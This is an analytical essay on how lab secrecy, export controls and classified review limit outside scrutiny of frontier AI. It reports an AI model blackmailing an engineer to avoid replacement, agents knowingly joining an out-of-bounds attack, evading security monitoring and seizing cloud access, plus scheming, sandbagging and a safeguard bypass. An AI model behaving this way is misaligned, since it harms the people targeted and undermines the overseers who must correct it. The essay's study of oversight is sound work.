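*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies an investigator's access after an incident by the records they can get. By this definition, the METR and Redwood team had grey-box access, with records of what the agents did but not the weights or training data. The team could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

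The terms of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the model. OpenAI later disclosed in a technical report that these agents had trained while an earlier message board was open to them. This bears directly on the cause of the behaviour, and only OpenAI could have established it. The investigation also stopped at July 13, although agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. They eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

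METR has asked for more access than it got here. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists its requests as the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and automated searches of the training data for similar incidents. The investigators got interviews and nearly complete transcripts, which were enough to establish what the agents did but not why training produced agents that would do it.

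### What insiders find

Labs probably find most of the misalignment in their own models, because they see a model months before anyone else and can watch it during training. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, every frontier lab now has a team that tries to work out what its models are doing.

The labs have also disclosed embarrassing results. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. In the same document, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because of how much scheming it had found. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also describes a second escape by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI disclosed that September.

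Insiders with access may still not understand what they see. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet around May 26, about six weeks before the attack began. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a message board again, and they advised that the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, but the leaders responsible for such incidents still did not understand how important the agents' communication was. Tests resumed on July 7. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side.

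Outsiders with more access might not have prevented this, because they could have misread the same signs, but they would have had less reason to want the tests to continue. Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI argues that labs cannot be fully trusted to tell the public how safe their models are. As Axios notes, the companies largely decide when to report worrying behaviour, so the public learns only what they found and chose to publish.

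The METR and Redwood report quoted more of the models' reasoning, which matters for judging misalignment, than OpenAI's report did. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none of that reasoning in the models' own words. The METR and Redwood investigators published up to thirty passages, the most OpenAI would allow, and paraphrased others. Readers could see agents acknowledge that the attack was out of bounds and join it anyway.

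But the investigators were not fully independent. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed every important removal. They also admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted AI investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as American air-crash investigators.

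They also depended on OpenAI's technology. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The value of one more group

The *AuditBench* results give a rough idea of when a second group of examiners is worth having. With only a chat interface, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 17 of 64 runs, or 27%. When it could also read conversations generated by Petri, an automated testing tool, it succeeded in 41 of 64, or 64%. If the runs were independent, a second attempt with chat alone would raise the chance of at least one success from 27% to 46%, or to 74% if the second attempt also used Petri.

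Yet Petri did slightly worse than chat alone across all the hidden behaviours, at 30.9% against 35.5%. So a group with a worse overall record can still be valuable if it finds what others miss. The calculation probably overstates the value of repeating a method, because the 64 runs covered only four models, and a method that fails on a model once may well fail on it again. A tenth group asking similar questions through the same chat window would probably add little, but a group with a new method, or the first to see the training data, could add a great deal.

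No one knows how often this happens outside experiments. Nobody counts cases of misalignment by who found them, and such a count would miss the cases labs keep to themselves and outsiders' unsuccessful searches. Emergent misalignment is one striking discovery, and the Hugging Face investigation is one case. OpenAI's report in that case drew partly on the outsiders' work, so it is hard to say what OpenAI would have learned alone. The outsiders did show that the first transcripts covered less than a third of the activity, and they received a far more complete set after pointing this out.

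Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents trying to evade security monitoring, but they ran out of time to review most of the results. A second outside team could have started with the unreviewed results.

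## How each security measure reduces outside examination

The METR and Redwood investigators worked inside OpenAI by invitation, and a locked-down lab might never have let them in. But lockdown combines several measures, and some reduce outside examination much more than others. The grades below are rough judgments, because nobody has measured how much security each measure adds or how much outside examination it prevents.

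| Measure | Whom it excludes | Protection gained | Scrutiny lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarding weights | Anyone who wants their own copy | High: thieves cannot run or retrain the model | Low while outsiders can still query the model |
| Release to approved users only | Everyone the lab has not chosen | Moderate: less misuse, less copying through answers | Moderate to high, depending on who gets in |
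| Vetting by nationality or clearance | Foreigners, and people who fail or refuse vetting | Moderate: fewer openings for spies | Moderate to high: foreign staff and testers drop out |
| Compartments among staff | Colleagues on other teams | High for methods: one spy learns only a part | Moderate: fewer insiders can see a whole problem or report it |
| Bans on publishing methods | Academic reviewers, other labs | Moderate to high: rivals must steal or rediscover the methods | High: outsiders cannot check or reproduce results |
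| Silence about capabilities and safety evidence | Everyone outside, including legislators | Low against theft | Very high: outsiders do not know what to ask about |

### From guarded weights to silence

A lab can guard a model's weights and still let outsiders use the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier models typically stay on American servers while people around the world use the models over the internet. Outsiders cannot study the models' internal workings this way, but in the *AuditBench* experiment, studying internal workings helped less than good black-box tools did. A lab can also let outsiders fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, as OpenAI did for the group that discovered emergent misalignment. The loss of outside scrutiny becomes severe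 if a lab follows Aschenbrenner's advice and runs its models only in data centres with no outside connection, because nobody elsewhere can send the model a question.

Limiting a model to approved users makes misuse less likely and makes it harder for rivals to train on its answers. It also lets the lab choose its examiners. A company that uses a powerful hacking model to find flaws in its own software has little reason to check whether the model deceives people.

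Compartments mostly limit scrutiny by insiders, but outsiders depend on insiders to tell them when something is wrong. Staff at OpenAI had noticed the message boards before the Hugging Face attack, but the company's leaders did not grasp their importance. Strict compartments would make it even harder to connect warnings like these, and fewer people would know enough to alert a regulator.

A ban on publishing methods would have prevented some useful corrections. Because Anthropic published its auditing game, other researchers were able to rebuild it with a different model, and they found that some results did not carry over. A lab could keep publishing this kind of work while withholding the methods that make its models more capable, although the two sometimes overlap.

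Withholding information about capabilities and safety evidence reduces outside scrutiny the most, because other kinds of scrutiny depend on disclosure. Outsiders cannot ask to test a model they have never heard of or find the mistake in a safety case they cannot read.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo made the fullest argument against this kind of silence in an April 2025 post for the AI Futures Project. He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before the end of the decade, and that by default its existence would stay secret for some months. He guesses that labs in 2025 announced a capability three to nine months after developing it. He expects this gap to grow, partly because fewer people need to know about a lab's AI once it does most of the research.

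As a result, he expects only a few dozen people to be checking whether the newest systems are aligned. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. Many of these decisions would be judgment calls that no test could settle. In one of his examples, researchers propose redesigning a system so that people can probably monitor its high-level thoughts, but the redesign would take a lot of time and money, would make the system less powerful and might not work. Because the system has behaved well so far, people in a hurry could easily talk themselves out of the redesign, and nobody outside would know they had considered it.

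Kokotajlo uses "misaligned" more broadly than most people do. He includes systems with the wrong goals and systems whose good behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar conditions. He also includes systems that do what their makers intended but with disastrous side effects, and systems that reflect their makers' vanity or recklessness. Better tests might help insiders find wrong goals, but insiders are badly placed to notice their own vices. A larger and more varied group would be more likely to notice those vices and foresee side effects.

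He used to favour secrecy. He thought that openness would set off an intense race, which would go to someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He gave up that view for several reasons:

- He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a lab announces its progress, and that a serious slowdown would take an international agreement.
- He expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening even if the American public does not. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress but failed to hide from the Soviet Union.
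- He had thought of openness too simply, as a choice between releasing the weights and telling the public almost nothing.
- He had not taken seriously enough the danger that secrecy would concentrate power in a few hands.

His compromise is to keep the weights away from terrorists while telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting scientists study them. He wants chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Reporting rules would then make the promise hard to break. Once its models reached certain test scores, a lab would publish its best internal results on every important measure of capability. It would also publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

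The lab would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it was still using internally, so that they could look for faults and do alignment research. Kokotajlo estimates that measures like these would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Going from 30 people to 10,000 is a more than 300-fold increase, which is within his range, but discoveries would grow more slowly than the number of researchers because many would ask similar questions. He does not specify whether the researchers could fine-tune the models, which was necessary to discover emergent misalignment.

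Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the final decisions, but he hopes that a much wider range of people would join the argument beforehand. He is more confident that secrecy is dangerous than that any particular set of rules would fix it.

### What openness would cost

Giving thousands of people access to unreleased models creates a risk of misuse. Kokotajlo proposes monitoring them, and ten thousand known researchers are much easier to monitor than the customers of a public chatbot. But some safety tests need a version of the model with its restrictions removed, and an honest tester's request can then look the same as an attacker's. A lab could limit each researcher's use of the model and have people read a sample of the conversations, though this would not catch all misuse.

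In a post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. He thinks project leaders and the White House will exaggerate this harm, since China will probably know most of the information through spying, and the arguments in a safety case would not help it race faster. This reply is weaker where a safety case touches on algorithmic secrets. In that case, the lab might have to publish the main argument and let a smaller group check the details.

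The reply also assumes that lockdown fails. If lockdown worked, China would learn something new from an announcement. Still, a fact such as "our model now does most of our research" is at least as hard to contain as an algorithmic secret. So it is quite possible for a lab to protect its weights well but fail to hide its capabilities from a foreign intelligence service. Secrecy would then mainly keep the domestic public from learning about them.

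Other American labs are harder for Kokotajlo's argument to deal with, because they presumably spy on each other much less than China spies on them. Publishing internal results would show rival labs which goals are within reach and help them raise money, and outside access might let them train on the leading model's answers. Kokotajlo thinks rivals are already racing as hard as they can, but a company heading in the wrong direction can still speed up when it learns that a competitor has succeeded. Losing the lead would be serious if the leading lab would have used it for safety, but if the lab would have used it to build a stronger model, outsiders might do more good by knowing about that model.

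A lab that opened itself to outside examination alone would help its competitors and get nothing back, which is one reason Kokotajlo wants government rules as well as voluntary promises. Rules that applied to every American lab would spread the disadvantage among them, though foreign labs would still benefit.

### Who could study the restricted models of 2026

Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 to comply with US govt* reports that the organisations Anthropic selected to use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 belonged to a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing.

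On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* describes those with access to Mythos 5 as selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. An alignment researcher might work for one of these organisations, but studying alignment was not a listed reason for access.

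According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations joined Anthropic's own teams in spending thousands of hours trying to get past the model's safeguards before its release. This tested whether people could misuse the model. A tester who tricks a model into writing malware has found a hole in its safeguards, which is different from finding that the model is misaligned.

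Some kinds of misalignment are also hard to study in the public version. When Fable 5's filters detect a request that might help a hacker, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch many harmless requests too, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). So an outsider trying to study how Fable 5 behaves during a hacking task would often be studying Opus 4.8. Researchers with only a filtered public version would struggle to reproduce a failure like the Hugging Face attack, which arose during a hacking test.

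OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra presents a similar difficulty, because the company said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities. AISI was able to test Astra before its public release, according to a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

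AISI had also studied Mythos 5 and published findings about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour". But Anthropic did not let it test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before releasing it to approved partners on September 1, so AISI could not check whether the troubling behaviour persisted before those partners began using the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that similar American organisations did get access, and that AISI had never before been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it was released. In October the British government said that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump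 Policy*.

### The June order on foreign nationals

The US government had restricted access by nationality a few months earlier, at very short notice. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export control order requiring the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

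Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans, though its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to selected partners |
| June 12 | Anthropic cuts off all customers | Anthropic cuts off all customers |
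| June 26 | No change | The government permits access for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic restores access |

The controls therefore lasted 18 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations, all American, were the first to regain Mythos 5. The June 26 letter, as Reddie quotes it, covered only Mythos 5. Under that wording, Anthropic's foreign staff could use the version with fewer safeguards for a few days, but not the one meant for the public.

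The government relied on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Reddie considers it debatable whether existing law extends this to someone who only uses a model over the internet. If it does, the government could bar foreign researchers from black-box testing as well as from accessing the weights.

The government issued the order in response to a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a theft. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The order stopped most other outsiders from looking for further weaknesses. Researchers may hesitate to report the next one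 if doing so could make everyone lose access to a model, although Anthropic has since set up a programme for security researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic regained permission after training a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the public model a little harder to study. According to Engadget, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic he was lifting the ban on Fable 5 because the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks.

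The order's effect on foreign safety researchers depended on their employer. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans foreign* (Gold, 2026) reported that many of Anthropic's own foreign staff would be unable to use the two models. The government let them return to Mythos 5 after two weeks. From June 26, foreigners at the listed American organisations could use it too, but those at European universities or AISI still could not. Foreign researchers could still study older models, which is some help, but newer models may fail in ways that older ones do not.

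An 18-day interruption would not ruin a long research project, but it could take up all of a short one, such as the outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A future order might also last longer. If labs learn to check nationality, the government could exclude foreigners without cutting off American customers, and the companies would have less reason to fight it. A source told Gold that early discussions of the Trump administration's recent executive order on AI even included banning foreigners from working on such models at all, though the idea never made it into a draft.

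## Who can hold a secret AI programme to account

An outside researcher who finds a fault in a model cannot make the developer fix it. If the developer ignores the warning, someone with power over the developer has to act. In a democracy that usually means a legislature, a court or the voters, who often hear about the problem from a whistleblower or the press. Classification hinders all five by limiting information to people who have a security clearance and need it for their work.

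| Who acts | What they can do | What they need to know | What classification does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislature | Hold hearings, cut funding, pass laws | That the programme exists and how it checks its models | A few members learn the facts and cannot discuss them openly |
| Courts | Order disclosure, compensation or a halt | Who suffered harm, and what caused it | The government can withhold the evidence |
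| Press | Make a problem public | What a source saw, preferably with documents | Sources risk prison |
| Whistleblowers | Warn any of the others | Whom they may lawfully tell | Very few people may lawfully listen |
| Voters | Replace those in charge | What the government is doing, before an election | They may find out years too late |

### What Congress learns

Congress can oversee secret work without making it public. Federal law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed, and their members may read classified material. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The Defense Department can likewise brief only the senior members of the defence committees on its most secret programmes.

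These few members often have to judge what they hear without expert help. In July 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, about secret surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he felt unable to evaluate the programme because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff, but the programme continued.

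Even specialists misjudged most of the models in the sandbagging experiment, and a senator would find it at least as hard to judge whether a model is misaligned. A senator with an hour's briefing and no adviser would mostly have to trust whoever gave the briefing. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. The Government Accountability Office has since taken on some of that work.

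Most of Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion. Officials funded it from War Department budget lines with uninformative names. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of waste in war spending, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to stop, and Truman agreed without learning what the plant was for. In 1944, when the project needed more money, Stimson and his colleagues briefed seven congressional leaders, who helped get the money approved without telling other members what it was for. Truman heard the full story in April 1945, after becoming president.

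Writing for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo argues that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. There were also military reasons for secrecy. But the need for money forced officials to tell at least a few legislators. Frontier labs pay for their models with private money, so a secret project inside one of them might never have to ask Congress for anything.

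### Courts and the press

Courts can act only on evidence, and the government can sometimes keep it from them. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed while carrying secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) that the Air Force could withhold its accident report, which no judge had read. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures, and the families said it contained no military secrets. The government could use the same state secrets privilege to withhold an incident report from a secret AI project, whether the report contained real secrets or only embarrassing mistakes.

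Nobody can sue over an AI project they have never heard of, and it is easier to sue a company over risks that the public already knows about. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in November 2026, asking a court to freeze frontier AI development because of the danger of cyberattacks and catastrophe. It is too early to know whether a judge will take the request seriously.

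In December 2005, the *New York Times* exposed the surveillance that had worried Rockefeller, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. One of the paper's sources, a Justice Department lawyer, spent years under criminal investigation. Leaks can expose a secret programme when official oversight fails, but they depend on someone willing to take that risk, and they may come late. A two-year delay would be very long for a project that improves its models every few months.

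### The confidential framework of 2026

The United States already reviews some frontier models under rules that the public cannot read. The review grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government licenses medicines. The technology industry and other White House officials objected. Trump then cancelled the signing of a first executive order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation.

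On June 2 he signed a milder one, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It sets out the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
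4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to selected partners, which may be well before the public release. The order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence. It concerns hacking ability, so it does not require anyone to check whether a model is misaligned. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the review to operate as a classified intelligence function, because the NSA decides what the review covers. The Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian centre for testing AI, has only a consulting role.

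Officials finished the detailed framework by August 1 and briefed selected companies on August 4. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day's meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) notes that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

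CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but his statement did not reveal the results.

On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards and legal authority the government was using, who made the decisions, and whether independent experts could help test the models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of them, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which makes him a member of the Gang of Eight.

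Five weeks later, Congress still lacked full access, judging by a letter to Trump from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Another 26 organisations signed it, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that showing the rules only to the largest companies could help those companies stay ahead.

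A White House spokesperson replied that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* also reports the argument that national security tests may contain classified information. This is quite persuasive for the tests themselves. If the questions became public, a developer could train its model to answer them, and the scores would mean much less. A Semafor columnist adds that knowing early what a model can do in cyberattack and defence is strategically valuable, so a government would want to keep that knowledge private.

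But these reasons mostly concern test questions and results. A government could publish which models it reviews, what legal authority it relies on and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions. The same columnist points out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complains that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release models, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. In its proposed court order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for the records by September 30 and an index justifying anything the agencies withheld.

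On October 30 the government sent an index and none of the records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it listed 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners who could use a model early

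The government gave several grounds for withholding the records, including national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. It claimed it could not separate out any part of a record for release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6, so a judge may still order some disclosure.

The framework remains secret for now. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it would affect testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

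Americans voted in congressional elections on November 3, four days after the government's refusal. In polling CBS News reported in September, nearly two-thirds of respondents thought government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately, but they could not check that opinion against the rules.

### Whistleblowers with and without clearances

The law treats an employee of an AI company very differently from an employee of an intelligence agency. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives some company staff specific protection:

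| | Safety staff at a frontier developer in California | Staff of an intelligence agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate | Superiors, an inspector general, or the congressional intelligence committees |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A serious problem, abuse or breach of law, or a false statement to Congress |
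| If the employer retaliates | They can sue | They can appeal within the executive branch, but generally not to a court |
| If they go to the press | The act does not protect them, and the company may dismiss or sue them | They may go to prison if they reveal classified facts |

The California protections apply to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees in the state have general protection when they report a breach of the law. That protection may not cover an engineer who notices that a model is deceiving its testers, because a model can be misaligned without anyone breaking a law.

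Company staff elsewhere have less legal protection. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* describes a lack of federal AI legislation and argues that an executive order aimed at state laws leaves companies and states in legal uncertainty. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would cover staff nationwide who report AI security flaws or violations and stop employers from using contracts to remove that right. In August 2026 the five senators were still asking for a federal law on how the government evaluates frontier models.

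An intelligence employee who wants to warn Congress normally starts with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence, who answered to President Trump, held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible. Congress received it only after the inspector general told the committees it existed.

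Kokotajlo argues that if the president has already approved a secret AI project, the president's first thought about a whistleblower will be "Traitor!", and the White House can help discredit the warning. He also expects that the president would lack the expertise to judge the safety case and would hesitate to consult many outsiders, because any of them might leak. This is a prediction about a project that does not yet exist, but it doesn't depend on bad faith, since a president who sincerely believed the project was safe might react the same way.

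Lockdown could put company staff under the stricter rules. If the government classified a model's capabilities, an engineer could no longer lawfully describe them to California's attorney general unless the officials there had clearances too. General warnings would also become harder to make. In July 2026 more than 1,000 AI company employees publicly asked the government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. Cleared staff can hold such views, but they normally have to submit writing about their work for official review before publishing it.

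### How a small group could take power

Secrecy also protects the people in charge of a project from scrutiny. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems could do the work of these soldiers and officials, the plotters would need far fewer helpers.

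Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at a lab could train models to be secretly loyal to them, and armies and ministries might then adopt those models. Or a few people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. A secret loyalty could be very hard to find. The team that failed Anthropic's auditing game knew there was something to look for, which auditors of a real system might not know.

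Davidson and colleagues want labs to guard their models closely, because thieves or rogue employees could otherwise tamper with the models' loyalties. They also want labs to share information about what the models can do and to give several independent groups access to them. They advise governments to avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

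Project leaders might also hold on to power without having planned to take it. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear being put on trial for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI systems how to avoid being tried.

Abuses well short of a coup are possible with existing models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the 2026 framework "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its new models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. The centre describes two hypothetical abuses under secret rules. An administration could give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or it could hold up one company's model while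 approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The centre accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional veto.

Aschenbrenner replies in *Situational Awareness* that it would be worse to leave such power with a company. Governments have constitutions, courts and a military chain of command that have lasted for centuries, and voters can remove their leaders. A chief executive answers mainly to a board, which may be weak. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most staff threatened to leave. Congress could also impeach a president who misused a state AI project, but has no such power over company executives.

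This is a good reason to prefer public to private control, but a weaker one for secret public control. Congress cannot impeach anyone over conduct it never hears about, and a court cannot stop a programme if nobody can prove that it exists. For this reason, some proposals for a government-run project would add an oversight board. The reply also relies on people inside the state who would refuse an unlawful order. An AI system would refuse only if its training had led it to, which the public could not check if the project were secret.

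## How a government-run project could house safety work

Defenders of a government-run project answer the charge that lockdown removes scrutiny by proposing to put safety researchers inside the guarded area, where they could study the newest models from the first day of training. These researchers would work for an employer with less need to launch products, and the project's rules could give them the authority to stop work, which outsiders lack. Kokotajlo wants at least ten thousand outside researchers to examine unreleased models, but a few hundred insiders who can halt a training run might be more useful.

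### Aschenbrenner's and Gladstone's proposals

Aschenbrenner describes such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a prediction, and expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the army would not necessarily employ the researchers. The labs and cloud companies would form a joint venture with the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

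Part of his safety argument is that rival companies can use their lead over China for safety work only if they all slow down together, which a merged project would not have to negotiate. He also thinks regulation would be too slow once AI systems start improving one another rapidly. In his example, leaders see ambiguous alignment results and consider delaying the next training run by three months, then hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a proper chain of command to make that decision. He is confident that start-ups would decide worse than a government project, but not that a government project would decide well.

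Even with a clear chain of command, someone has to tell the decision-makers if the model is misaligned. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They would require several leaders to approve any major training run that carried a higher risk of losing control, with one representing strategy, another security and another control of the AI. A former intelligence executive suggested to them that the project also needs an ombudsman for AI control, a full-time expert who reports directly to the project's leaders and has some authority over what it develops and uses.

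They also want the oversight team to talk to technical researchers constantly. Lab insiders told them that some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Under their plan, researchers would have a duty to report problems. The project could halt if there was a serious security breach, if evidence emerged that a superintelligence would be too hard to control, or if oversight was about to fail.

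The plan would leave some commercial pressure in place, because a safety researcher who objected to a model could still cost investors a lot of money. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything, since large cloud companies alone expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They would therefore let private investors profit from models that the project could sell securely, while the government paid for security, control research and oversight.

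### A design with its own checks

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contains the most detailed plan for safety work inside such a project. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but proposes ways to make the project less dangerous if it does. Several of her proposals could substitute for outside checks.

| Safety feature | How it would work | Outside check it would replace |
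| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting triggers | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list | Published test results and incident reports |
| Dissent channel | A panel hears a researcher's objection and tries to resolve it | Whistleblowers and the press |
| Pause rules | Any technical employee can stop a training run | Court orders and public pressure |
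| Board | Experts approve or refuse new training runs and new internal uses | Regulators, and academic review of safety cases |
| Audit team | Checks that staff follow the rules, and looks for weaknesses in the safety methods | Independent testers such as METR |
| Risk monitoring team | Estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | Outside forecasters and critics |

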